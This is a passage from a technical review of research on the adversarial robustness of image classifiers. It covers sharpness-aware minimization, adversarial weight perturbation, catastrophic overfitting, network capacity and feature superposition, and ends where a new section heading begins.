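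This supports the idea that SGD leaves learnable features unlearned, but it is weak evidence about adversarial robustness, since a hard feature needn't be robust. In CIFAR-MNIST the hard feature is the photograph and the easy one is a handwritten digit, which is probably more difficult for an attacker to disguise. A network that learned the photograph better could therefore become easier to attack. If SAM's robustness comes from balanced learning, the additional features it helps the network learn must be mostly robust, and the probes don't test that.

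### Fewer bugs or more robust features?

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* tests more directly whether SAM's features are more robust and finds that they are not. It separates attacks that manipulate a predictive feature from the "adversarial bugs" mentioned earlier, which exploit a blind spot in one network.

To tell bugs from features, the researchers trained four more networks in the same way as the attacked network, but from different random starting weights. They measured how much the attack changed the average prediction of these four networks, then divided by the typical difference in that prediction between ordinary images of the two classes. A score near 1 means that the attack changes the prediction about as much as switching to an ordinary image of the other class would. If the score is near 0, the attack barely affects the other networks, which suggests a bug.

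On the standard CIFAR-10 network, bugs were common only in weak attacks. At 1/255, 51.4% of successful attacks scored below 0.05, compared with 0.1% at 8/255. Bugs also seem to occupy narrow regions. When the researchers applied small random crops, rotations and colour changes, 85.7% of images from attacks built not to transfer to other networks returned to their original label, compared with 4.5% of ordinary attacked images. SAM could therefore plausibly remove bugs by favouring flatness, without changing which features the network uses.

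At 1/255, SAM reduced the share of successful attacks that were bugs from 51.4% to 9.2%. Multiplying these shares by the attack's success rates gives roughly 17 bugs per 100 test images on the standard network and 2 on the SAM network, while other successful attacks rise from about 16 to 19. The drop in bugs is therefore enough to explain the whole gain in robust accuracy. At 3/255, the share of bugs fell from 32.3% to 8.0%, but robust accuracy rose by less than 4 points, so the attacker could usually succeed by manipulating features instead.

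The researchers then estimated how large a perturbation must be to manipulate the features themselves. They computed the attack's gradients on the four additional networks, so that the attack would rely on features those networks shared, and recorded the smallest perturbation that fooled the network under test.

| Training | CIFAR-10, average $\ell_2$ length | SVHN, average $\ell_2$ length |
|---|---|---|
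| Standard | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| SAM | 0.38 | 0.59 |
| Adversarial | 1.61 | 1.03 |

On CIFAR-10, the SAM network's features were exactly as easy to manipulate as the standard network's, while adversarial training made features about four times harder to manipulate. This contradicts Zhang and colleagues' explanation. It also weakens the argument against the capacity claim, because if SAM only removes bugs, its gain in robustness is not evidence about reliance on brittle features.

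The method assumes that networks trained from different starting weights learn the same features. If one network learns a brittle feature that the other four miss, an attack on that feature looks like a bug. SAM might also make the five networks more alike, which would lower the count of bugs without removing any. Neither problem obviously explains why the minimum perturbation stayed the same. That measurement is the best evidence so far on what SAM does to features, but it covers only two datasets, with one value of $\rho$ for each. Nobody has repeated it on the CIFAR-100 networks, which showed the largest relative gains.

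It doesn't contradict Springer and colleagues. SAM could improve a network's representation of hard features while leaving all its features as brittle as before.

The same paper revisits the "robust" training images that Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt from an adversarially trained network. A standard network trained on these images kept 42.2% accuracy against attacks at 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, where the adversarially trained network kept 61.6%. Bugs can't explain the gap, since only 6.4% of the successful attacks at 8/255 scored below 0.05. The researchers conclude that the network had again learned non-robust features, even from images designed to exclude them. They suggest that robust features are partly made up of brittle ones, so the choice of images doesn't determine which features a network will use. A shortage of robust features in the data would not explain this result, but robust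 features may still be harder to learn through ordinary training.

### Robustness that appears early and then fades

SGD may also learn robust features and then lose them. *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that this happens in the first layers of networks during standard training. The paper covers natural corruptions such as noise, blur and contrast changes, not adversarial attacks.

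They compared a ResNet-18's activations for clean and corrupted versions of the same images during training. In the early layers, the two sets of activations were most alike near the start of training and then drifted apart, more so for severe corruptions. Similarity did not decline this way in the deeper layers. An estimate of how much information the early layers' activations kept under corruption declined in the same way as their similarity. This second measure was useful because high similarity could just mean that the early layers had not learned much yet.

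Yang and colleagues also froze the early layers as they were at different points in training and retrained the rest of the network. The loss was flatter under input perturbations when the early layers came from the start of training than when they came from the end. This suggests two remedies. The first is to stop updating the early layers after an initial phase. The second is to let training continue, later reset those layers to their earlier weights, and then change them only slowly. On ImageNet-C, a set of corrupted ImageNet pictures, a ResNet-50 reached 39.2% accuracy with standard training, 39.8% with SAM, 42.5% with the first remedy and 43.1% with the second.

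The remedies add no parameters, so the network evidently had enough capacity for more robust early layers and had learned them earlier in training. In a test with MobileNetV2 on 100 ImageNet classes, clean accuracy fell only from 84.6% to 84.2%, so the later changes to those layers added little accuracy. This is evidence against both limited capacity and an inability to learn as explanations, at least for poor resistance to corruption.

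It is much weaker evidence about adversarial attacks, because robustness to corruptions and robustness to attacks don't always improve together. SAM with $\rho = 0.3$ raised the CIFAR-10 accuracy of Zhang and colleagues' PreActResNet-18 under AutoAttack from 31.7% to 47.8%, but lowered its accuracy on corrupted images from 34.9% to 32.6%.

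## Perturbing the weights during adversarial training

SAM perturbs the weights while a network trains on unchanged images. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) perturbs them during adversarial training, so each update has to lower the loss on attacked images with the weights perturbed. Researchers have used AWP to reduce robust overfitting, and some have drawn conclusions from it about how much capacity robustness requires.

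### Two perturbations at once

Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, wanted to close the gap between robustness on training images and on new ones. After 200 epochs of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, their PreActResNet-18 withstood attacks on 84% of training images but only 43% of test images. AWP adds a second maximisation to the usual objective:

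$$\min_w \; \max_{v \in \mathcal{V}} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\lVert x_i' - x_i \rVert \le \varepsilon} \ell\left(f_{w+v}(x_i'),\, y_i\right)$$

Each image $x_i$ gets its own attack $x_i'$, while the weight change $v$ is the same for all images. The set $\mathcal{V}$ limits the change separately in each layer $l$:

$$\lVert v_l \rVert \le \gamma \lVert w_l \rVert$$

With $\gamma = 0.01$, for example, the norm of the change to a layer's weights can be at most 1% of the norm of the weights themselves. This limit scales with the weights, so it avoids the scale problem of SAM's fixed $\rho$.

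A training step goes as follows:

1. Attack every image in the batch with ten PGD steps at the current weights $w$.
2. Keep the attacked images fixed and move the weights one step uphill on their average loss, within the limit for each layer. This gives $w + v$.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss at $w + v$ on the same attacked images.
4. Subtract $v$ again and apply the update to the original weights.

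The second step adds about 8% to the training time. The table gives robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack for a PreActResNet-18 with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255.

| Dataset | Adversarial training, best epoch | Adversarial training, end | With AWP, best epoch | With AWP, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 53.36% | 44.49% | 59.12% | 55.87% |
| CIFAR-10 | 52.79% | 44.44% | 55.39% | 54.73% |
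| CIFAR-100 | 27.22% | 20.82% | 30.71% | 30.28% |

AWP nearly eliminates robust overfitting on the two CIFAR datasets and raises peak robust accuracy. The gains persist under AutoAttack, though they can be smaller. For a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose from 52.60% to 54.04% with ordinary adversarial training and from 53.08% to 56.17% with TRADES. Clean accuracy changed by less than a point in both cases.

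The peak on CIFAR-10 rose by 2.6 points with the same architecture and data, which matters for the capacity claim. When Rice and colleagues doubled the width of a larger network, the peak rose by only 1.4 points. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different networks, but a better training procedure can evidently raise the peak as much as a considerable increase in size.

Wu and colleagues attribute the improvement to a flatter loss surface around the weights. They moved the weights in random directions, generated new adversarial images at each point and plotted the loss. During ordinary adversarial training, the loss surface stayed flat until robustness peaked at epoch 103, then became sharper as the gap between training and test robustness widened. Raising $\gamma$ made the surface flatter and the gap smaller.

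But a small gap isn't always good. At $\gamma = 0.02$ the gap was smallest, but robustness was lower on both training and test images. Stopping training early also gave a small gap, mainly because the network withstood attacks on only about 60% of its training images.

The direction of the weight change matters a lot. Random changes had almost no effect on test robustness up to $\gamma = 0.3$. They flattened the loss only at about $\gamma = 0.6$ and above, where they also made the network hard to train. AWP achieved similar flatness with $\gamma = 0.005$.

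### Which images drive the perturbation

AWP changes the weights to raise the average loss of the batch. As in ordinary training, images with a large loss have the most influence on the change, so those that the network already gets wrong tend to dominate it.

Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training*, tested whether that is desirable. They grouped attacked images by their current loss, with each group covering a range of losses from $p$ to $q$:

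$$\mathrm{LSC}[p,q] = \{x' : p \le \ell(f_w(x'), y) \le q\}$$

LSC stands for "loss stationary condition". PreActResNet-18s were then trained on CIFAR-10 with only one group of images determining the weight perturbation, although every image still contributed to the training update. Robust overfitting disappeared when images with a small loss determined the perturbation. With large-loss images, overfitting remained and robustness got worse.

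These results match the group's experiments with removing small-loss images, and they are ambiguous in the same way. Yu and colleagues conclude that training must avoid memorising "easy-to-learn" examples, but the small-loss images may again include many hard ones that the network has recently memorised.

Robust weight perturbation computes the weight change only from images whose loss is below a threshold. It takes up to ten steps to increase the loss on those images, and stops once every image in the batch has reached the threshold. A threshold of zero gives ordinary adversarial training, and an infinite one gives adversarial weight perturbation (AWP). The best threshold on CIFAR-10 was 1.7. Most losses are higher than that early in training, so the method barely perturbs the weights until later.

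With this threshold, the PreActResNet-18's peak robust accuracy under 20-step PGD was 58.55%, compared with 55.54% for AWP and 52.32% for ordinary adversarial training in the same experiments. PGD may exaggerate the improvement. On a WideResNet-34-10, the new method beat AWP by 4.3 points under PGD but by only 0.8 points under an attack that uses the Carlini and Wagner loss. With TRADES, the gains were 1.3 points under PGD and 2.2 points under the other attack. The method therefore seems to help, but the size of the gain depends on the attack and the training loss.

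### Does resisting weight changes use up capacity?

Yu and colleagues also varied the size of the weight perturbation in AWP, training the PreActResNet-18 with 0, 1/8, 1/4, 1/2, 1, 2, 4 and 8 times a base value of $\gamma$. Peak robust accuracy rose somewhat with small perturbations and then fell substantially with larger ones. They attribute the fall to the network having to "allocate more capacity" to defend against the weight changes, which leaves less for resisting attacks on the images.

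If that is right, it supports the capacity claim, because a network with plenty of capacity could do both. But the capacity explanation is an inference from the shape of one curve, and the experiment used only one architecture. The group also trained WideResNets, but each with a single perturbation size, so the paper doesn't test whether a larger network tolerates larger perturbations.

Other explanations fit the curve just as well. Wu and colleagues found a similar rise and fall and suggested that large perturbations make a network hard to train. AWP computes each update at $w + v$ and applies it at $w$. If the two points are far apart, the update may not suit $w$.

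Small changes to each layer's weights can compound into a large change in a network's scores. In a plain 18-layer ReLU network with no biases, normalisation or skip connections, shrinking every layer's weights by 1% reduces all the scores to 83% of their original values, and shrinking them by 8% reduces the scores to 22%. These changes only rescale the scores, and changes in the worst direction would do more damage. The figures are only illustrative, because a PreActResNet has normalisation and skip connections.

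If capacity is the limit, no setting of this network's weights can resist both large weight changes and attacks on images as well as separate networks could. If training is the limit, such a setting may exist, and a longer training schedule or a perturbation that grows gradually might find it. Robustness on the training images would fall in either case, so observing that fall doesn't show whether capacity or training is the limit.

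Yu and colleagues also argue that resistance to weight changes doesn't itself improve adversarial robustness, and that AWP helps mainly by suppressing overfitting. In their CIFAR-10 results, AWP raised robust accuracy at the end of training by 9.6 points. About 6.3 points came from a smaller decline after the peak, and the other 3.2 from a higher peak. The smaller decline clearly fits their account, and the higher peak might too, if overfitting is already lowering robust accuracy around the time it peaks.

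This conflicts with the idea that stability to weight changes brings stability to input changes, which Zhang, He and colleagues used to explain SAM's robustness. But these experiments, unlike theirs, used adversarial training, which already teaches a network to resist input changes, so perturbing the weights may add little.

### Spare capacity in adversarially trained networks

Weight perturbation can also measure how much a trained network depends on each of its layers. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning*, defined the "module robust criticality" of a layer $i$ as the largest increase in adversarial loss from changing that layer alone:

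$$\mathrm{MRC}_i = \max_{\lVert \Delta\theta_i \rVert \le 0.1 \lVert \theta_i \rVert} R(\theta + \Delta\theta_i) - R(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $\theta_i$ for the weights of layer $i$, and $R$ for the loss on attacked images. The limit of 0.1 is the paper's default.

The effect of perturbing the weights varied enormously between layers. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the worst-case change to the weights of one layer in the second stage raised the loss by 0.09 and lowered robust accuracy by 2.86 points. The worst-case change to a layer in the fourth stage raised the loss by 12.94 and lowered robust accuracy by 53.03 points, almost all the robustness the network had.

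Zhu and colleagues reasoned that a layer with low criticality has spare capacity, and they used it to regain clean accuracy:

1. Find the layer with the lowest criticality.
2. Freeze all other layers and train this one on unchanged images for ten epochs.
3. Mix the old and new weights, and choose the mixture with the highest clean accuracy among those that lose at most 0.1 points of robust accuracy.

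The table shows the gain in clean accuracy, in percentage points. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1.98 | 1.64 | 1.51 |
| ResNet-34 | 1.18 | 2.21 | 1.58 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 0.48 | 2.21 | 2.53 |

Robust accuracy under ten-step PGD changed by between −0.02 and +0.10 points. The third step partly guarantees this, since it rejects any mixture that loses more than 0.1 points. Clean accuracy rose in all nine cases, which the third step doesn't guarantee.

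These gains are evidence against a simple capacity limit. If an adversarially trained network had used all its capacity, it could become more accurate on clean images only by losing some robustness. The same network instead gained up to 2.5 points of clean accuracy with no measurable loss of robustness. Part of the usual loss of clean accuracy must therefore come from how adversarial training chooses the weights, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that current methods don't fully use a network's capacity.

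There is weaker evidence that the spare capacity could hold more robust features. The retrained layer learned from unchanged images, so the features it added may well be non-robust. A layer may also tolerate weight changes because it holds several copies of the same information. Carletti and colleagues suggested that robust networks duplicate channels to protect signals from noise. A layer that did this would appear to have spare capacity even though the redundancy was useful.

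The choice of layer also mattered less than the term "critical" suggests. Retraining the ResNet-18's most critical layer raised clean accuracy to 83.36% and left robust accuracy at 52.48%, compared with 83.44% and 53.65% for the least critical layer. Retraining the two least critical layers together gave no better clean accuracy than retraining one and lowered robust accuracy to 52.47%, so any spare capacity doesn't simply add up across layers.

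The criticality scores may be too low as well. To save time, Zhu and colleagues attacked the images once, on the original network, and reused those attacks as they changed the weights. Wu and colleagues had warned that fixed attacks severely underestimate the loss at changed weights. Zhu and colleagues prove that retraining a layer within the same distance can't raise the loss by more than the layer's criticality, but the proof holds only if criticality is calculated from the true worst case.

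The results still support a weaker form of the capacity claim. For the ResNet-18, the gain shrinks as the datasets get harder, and on Tiny-ImageNet it grows with network size. Both trends would be expected if harder tasks use more of a network's capacity and larger networks have more to spare. On CIFAR-10, however, the gain shrinks as the network gets larger. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the WideResNet had less clean accuracy to regain there, since adversarial training had left it at 87%, compared with about 95% after standard training.

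The direct statements about capacity in *Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning* are inconsistent. The main text states that the share of non-critical layers increases as networks get smaller and tasks get harder, but an appendix states that ResNet-18 has less redundant capacity than the larger networks and that redundancy decreases on more complex tasks. The sentence in the main text is probably a slip, because the reason given there, that simpler tasks need less capacity, supports the appendix.

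### Shortcuts in single-step training

Weight perturbation can also prevent catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained against FGSM suddenly loses its robustness to PGD. In *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2024) looked for the layers where it begins. They trained a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with input perturbations of up to 16/255 and randomly perturbed the weights of one layer at a time.

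The early layers were the most stable before the collapse, but they were the first to become sensitive and ended up the most distorted. The largest singular values of their convolution kernels, which measure how strongly a kernel can amplify its input, nearly tripled.

Lin and colleagues then deleted weights from the first five layers of a collapsed network. Deleting small weights made little difference. Deleting the largest 10% lowered accuracy under FGSM by 22 points and raised accuracy under PGD from almost nothing to 2.65%. The same deletion in the last layers had less effect. Lin and colleagues concluded that large weights in the early layers carry "pseudo-robust shortcuts", which protect against single-step attacks without making the network robust.

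The drop under FGSM is good evidence that the false robustness depends on these weights. The recovery under PGD is much less convincing, because 2.65% is far below the 10% that random guessing would give.

To prevent shortcuts from forming, Lin and colleagues perturb the early layers most. The perturbation of layer $l$ out of $L$, relative to the size of the weights, is

$$\lambda_l = \beta\left(1 - \left(\frac{\ln l}{\ln(L+1)}\right)^{0.3}\right)$$

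With 18 layers and $\beta = 0.05$ (the value used for FGSM with a random start at 16/255), this comes to 5% for the first layer, 1.8% for the second, 0.8% for the fifth and 0.03% for the last. A single gradient computation gives both the attack on the images and the weight change, so training takes only 7% longer than with FGSM alone. Unlike AWP, the method doesn't subtract the weight change after the update.

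The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

| Training | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with a random start | 42.88% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| The same with layer-wise weight perturbation | 43.14% | 26.04% | 15.69% | 8.04% |
| Ten-step PGD | 46.37% | 33.13% | 21.98% | 10.88% |

The original AWP did not prevent the collapse at 16/255, leaving the network with 88.47% clean accuracy and no robustness. A version that kept its weight changes prevented the collapse and reached 12.53% robust accuracy, but clean accuracy fell to 30.00%. Even random changes, when kept and weighted towards the early layers, gave 11.22% robust accuracy. In this setting, it seems to matter more that the weights keep moving than that they move in the worst direction. Against robust overfitting, however, random changes hardly helped.

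A shortage of capacity doesn't explain these results well. The same PreActResNet-18 can learn a robust solution at 12/255 or 16/255, and it loses it only because training makes a shortcut available. More capacity didn't prevent the shortcut either. With FGSM from a random start at 8/255, the PreActResNet-18 stayed robust, while the larger WideResNet-34 collapsed to 0.00%. With layer-wise perturbation, the WideResNet-34 reached 46.29% under 50-step PGD. This is only one comparison, and the smaller network also collapsed at 8/255 when Lin and colleagues trained it for 200 epochs instead of 30.

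### Varying size and perturbation together

Testing Yu and colleagues' capacity explanation would require adversarially training networks of several sizes, each with a range of weight perturbations. No published experiment seems to do this, although several cover part of it.

*Critical Influence of Overparameterization on Sharpness-aware Minimization* (2023) comes closest. It varied both network size and the perturbation radius $\rho$, but it trained with SAM and did not attack the images. The best $\rho$ tended to rise with network size. For ResNet-18s of different sizes on CIFAR-10, it was 0.01 for the smallest and 0.2 for the largest three. The capacity explanation predicts this trend, but the best $\rho$ was judged by clean validation accuracy.

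*Concave Certificates* (2026) varies width, depth and the input budget for networks trained on 1,000 MNIST images, and finds that the gap between training and test accuracy does not grow sharply with network size. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) compares sharpness under standard and adversarial training at budgets of 2/255 to 4/255, using small networks of fixed width. *S2O* (2026) derives a bound for random weight perturbations whose entries are correlated.

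A joint experiment also needs a fair way to compare perturbations across networks of different sizes. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) found that a random weight change of fixed total length affects a network's activations less as the network gets wider, because the change is spread over more weights. A wide network can therefore look flat merely because of its width.

AWP's relative limit may have the opposite bias. The table is for a layer with $h$ inputs, $h$ outputs and random weights of variance $1/h$, so its weight matrix has length $\sqrt{h}$ and its output is about as long as its input. It gives the change in the output when the weights are perturbed, as a fraction of the output's usual length.

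| Limit on the weight change | Random change | Worst change for one input |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed length $d$ | $d/\sqrt{h}$ | $d$ |
| $\gamma$ times the length of the weights | $\gamma$ | $\gamma\sqrt{h}$ |

At $\gamma = 0.01$, the worst change moves the output by 16% when the width is 256 and by 32% when it is 1,024. Real perturbations have to raise the loss on a whole batch, so they will usually move the output less. Still, if a wide network did no better than a narrow one at the same $\gamma$, the reason might be that its perturbation was stronger.

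A fairer comparison would sweep $\gamma$ separately for each width and match perturbations by how far they move the activations. The capacity explanation predicts that wider networks will then tolerate larger perturbations before their robustness falls, on both training images and new ones. If robustness falls at the same perturbation size for every width, or if longer training removes the drop in the smallest network, then training is limiting robustness, not capacity.

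## Limited width and features that share dimensions

In the accounts so far, a network that is too small relies on brittle patterns in the data. Limited capacity could also cause fragility more directly, even when the data contain no brittle patterns. A layer that is too narrow for all the features it has to represent stores some of them in overlapping directions, and an attacker can then use one feature to disturb another.

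Superposition occurs when a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. In this literature, a feature is any property of the input that a layer represents as a direction in its space of activations, whether or not it predicts a label. A layer with $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ perpendicular directions, so if it represents more than $m$ features, some of them overlap. This overlap causes interference between features, which usually does little harm because most features are absent from most inputs. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that a ReLU with a negative bias can remove the small amount of interference that remains. However, an attacker can activate many overlapping features at once.

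### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer with two dimensions stores three features in the directions $v_1 = (1, 0)$, $v_2 = (0, 1)$ and $v_3 = (0.71, 0.71)$. The overlap of two directions is their dot product, which is 0 between $v_1$ and $v_2$ and 0.71 between $v_3$ and each of the others. If the features have values $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, the layer holds $x_1v_1 + x_2v_2 + x_3v_3$. Taking the dot product of this sum with $v_3$ to read the third feature gives $x_3 + 0.71x_1 + 0.71x_2$, so the result also depends on the first two features.

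Now let the network's task be to name the largest feature:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value in the original input | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Network's reading | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Value after the attack | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Network's reading | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.92 |

The attacker lowers feature 1 by 0.1 and raises feature 2 by 0.2. Feature 1 is still by far the largest, but the network outputs "feature 3", which isn't present. If the network had three dimensions and the features had perpendicular directions, each feature's reading would equal its value, and the attacker could change the output only by changing which feature is actually the largest.

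Overlap isn't always harmful. If the three directions point 120 degrees apart, every pair has an overlap of −0.5, and each reading is 1.5 times the feature's value minus half the sum of all three values. The subtracted amount is the same for every reading, so the largest feature always has the largest reading. The harm depends on how the directions are arranged as well as on how many there are.

This differs from falling back on non-robust features, because the largest value determines the label and nothing in the data is misleading or faint. Ilyas and colleagues count any function of the input as a feature, so by their definition the network's reading of feature 3 may itself be non-robust. But a wider layer could read feature 3 robustly, while a faint texture is easy to overwrite whatever layer reads it.

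### The best attack and the ratio k/m

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) studied a larger version of this task. Each of $k$ classes has its own inputs, most of them zero, and the label is the class whose inputs have the largest total. A linear layer $W_e$ compresses the inputs into $m$ dimensions, and the network scores class $c$ along a direction $w_c$. An attack succeeds only if it changes the network's answer but not the true label, which the researchers recompute after each attack.

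To move an input from class $s$ to class $t$, the attacker has to raise the difference between their scores. A change $\delta$ raises it by $\delta \cdot W_e^\top(w_t - w_s)$, which is largest for a given length when $\delta$ points the same way as the other vector. The best attack with an $\ell_2$ budget $\varepsilon$ is therefore

$$\delta^\star = \varepsilon\,\frac{W_e^\top (w_t - w_s)}{\lVert W_e^\top (w_t - w_s)\rVert_2}$$

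In the three-feature example, the best attack from class 1 to class 3 changes features 1, 2 and 3 in the proportions −0.29, 0.71 and 0.29. The largest change is to feature 2, which belongs to neither class. If the feature directions were perpendicular, the proportions would be −1, 0 and 1.

PGD found almost the same attacks without using the formula. The cosine similarity between its perturbations and the predicted ones was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Shi and colleagues point out that the formula alone doesn't show that superposition causes the vulnerability, because it holds for any linear classifier of this kind, including one with perpendicular directions.

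Better evidence comes from experiments that fix $m$ and vary $k$. The table gives robust accuracy at a budget of 0.2.

| Dimensions | k/m = 1 | k/m = 2 | k/m = 3 | k/m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = 2 | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| m = 5 | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

More classes also give the attacker more wrong answers to aim for, so interference may not explain the whole decline. The column for k/m = 1 suggests that this other effect is small. The classes there have enough dimensions to avoid overlap, and the decline from two classes to five is about 7 points. With only two dimensions, the decline from two classes to six is 68 points.

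The ratio $k/m$ combines the two causes in the original hypothesis, because the number of features $k$ is one measure of task difficulty and the layer width $m$ is one measure of capacity. A harder task or a narrower layer forces more features into each dimension. Bubeck and Sellke's law also relates capacity to the size of the task, but through parameters and training examples. The ratio doesn't fully determine robustness, however. At equal ratios of 2 to 4, the wider layer was more robust by 11 to 28 points.

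When Stevinson and colleagues set $m$ equal to $k$, the network learned perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded at any budget they tried. (Robust accuracy can still be below 100% when $m = k$, for example if an attack changes which class really has the largest total.) However, this setting removes superposition by giving each class its own dimension, so it changes the layer's capacity relative to the task as well as the overlap between directions.

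### Overlap in image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues also trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10, with a layer of 2 to 10 dimensions just before the ten class scores. They treated the direction the network uses to score each class as that class's feature, and measured overlap as the average absolute cosine similarity between these directions.

| Dimensions | Overlap | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 2/255 |
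|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

Overlap shapes the attacks in the narrowest network. An attack that turned a truck into a car also changed the scores of the other eight classes. Across attacks, these side effects had a correlation of 0.89 with the pattern predicted from the overlaps, compared with 0.16 with ten dimensions.

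The last column fits less well with interference as the main cause. Widening the layer removed most of the overlap, but the attack still eliminated about 85% of clean accuracy, compared with 80% in the narrowest network. Stevinson and colleagues cite the flat column as evidence that vulnerability isn't a general result of low capacity, since accuracy on noisy and blurred images did rise with width. The flat column also suggests that the attacker had another weakness to exploit once the overlap was gone, such as interference in earlier layers or brittle features. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

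A wide layer can also have few effective dimensions, so the width of the architecture doesn't show how crowded the features are. In a 384-dimensional version of the network without the narrow layer, stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) reduced the number of dimensions needed to explain 95% of the variance from 29 to 6. The correlation between attacks and overlaps rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

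### What adversarial training does to superposition

Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggest in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. Their best evidence comes from a toy network that compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstructs them, while an attacker tries to increase the reconstruction error.

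Gorton and Lewis varied superposition in toy networks by changing how often each feature appeared, because a network stores more features when they are rare. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, except for a dip where the network stored features in opposite pairs. Changing how often features appear also changes the test inputs, but they argue that this should weaken the trend. When they trained the networks adversarially, superposition fell. In the pair of networks they compared in detail, average interference was about twice as high without adversarial training.

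Gorton and Lewis could test only the second direction in real networks, and only indirectly. They took ResNet-18s that other researchers had trained on ImageNet with different attack budgets and fitted sparse autoencoders to them. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rebuilds a layer's activations from a few vectors at a time, chosen from a large dictionary. The autoencoders rebuilt the activations of the more robust networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as a sign of less superposition. They could think of no other explanation, but one candidate is the duplicated channels that Carletti and colleagues found in adversarially trained networks. A layer full of near-copies should be easier to rebuild whether or not its features overlap.

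A different measure gives a different answer. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, also used sparse autoencoders, but counted "effective features" by how evenly activation is spread across the dictionary. If feature $i$ has a share $p_i$ of the total, the count is

$$F = e^{-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i}$$

Four features with equal shares count as 4, while shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% count as about 2.6.

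Adversarial training as much as doubled this count with two classes but reduced it by up to 60% with ten. Single-layer networks with 8 hidden units lost features, while those with 512 gained them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, early layers lost up to half of their effective features while late layers gained up to four times as many, and the gain disappeared when the network was a quarter as wide.

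Bereska and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on task complexity relative to capacity. A network with ample capacity can add features for defence, but one with scarce capacity has to drop some. This contradicts the prediction that greater robustness always means less superposition, but it fits the broader idea that the ratio of difficulty to capacity matters. ImageNet may be hard enough that a ResNet-18 has scarce capacity for it, which would reconcile the two results. However, both measures depend on how well the autoencoder recovers the network's features, and Bereska and colleagues describe theirs as a proxy, not a literal count.

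### Which features the network keeps

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, built 30 robust and 70 non-robust features into the toy network of Gorton and Lewis, multiplying the robust features' values by 6 and the non-robust features' values by 0.2. Under adversarial training, the network dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at all four sparsity levels tested. Under standard training, it dropped none at the two highest sparsity levels.

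The network was unlikely to represent the non-robust features. At the highest sparsity level, a typical input contains about seven of them, with a combined length of roughly 0.5. The attacker's budget is about 0.9, which is enough to erase all seven at once. Ignoring a non-robust feature also adds only 1/900 as much to the reconstruction error as ignoring a robust one. Because the network reconstructs its inputs rather than classifying them, "non-robust" here means small in magnitude, not misleading about a label.

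However, the experiment suggests that lower superposition could be a result of robustness rather than its cause. In this account, adversarial training makes brittle features useless, the network drops them, and superposition falls because fewer features remain. The evidence that adversarial training reduces superposition in real networks fits either explanation.

In an earlier experiment in the same paper, all 100 features had the same strength, but adversarial training still dropped more of them than standard training did. No feature was more brittle than another in the data, so interference between features that share dimensions is the more likely reason.

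The robust features must still share dimensions, because there are 30 of them in 20 dimensions. Elimadi reports that the features the network keeps tend to form opposite pairs. This arrangement is relatively safe, since activating one feature produces a negative value for its opposite, which the ReLU sets to zero. Twenty dimensions can hold 40 features in such pairs.

### Deep, narrow networks

*Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) reports that deep, narrow networks were more robust than shallow, wide ones for a given amount of computation. An objection in online discussion is that this conflicts with the idea that narrow layers cause more superposition and superposition causes vulnerability. If that idea were right, deep, narrow networks should be less robust than shallow, wide ones of similar size.

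The reply is that superposition depends on the number of features as well as the width. If two networks learn the same features and have the same total number of neurons, there is no obvious reason for the narrower one to have more superposition, because it can spread its features over more layers. The critic answered that a narrow layer must still pack more into each neuron if it carries the same information about each input. But nobody measured whether it does, and a narrow layer may hold fewer features.

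Results for individual layers fit the interference account less well. In *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2021), narrowing the first two of three stages of an adversarially trained network reduced its robustness, as expected if crowding does harm. But narrowing the last stage could improve robustness, until that stage became very narrow. Interference could still explain this if the narrower stage dropped enough features to leave the rest less crowded, but testing that would require counting the features in both the wider and narrower versions.

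### Separating interference from brittle features

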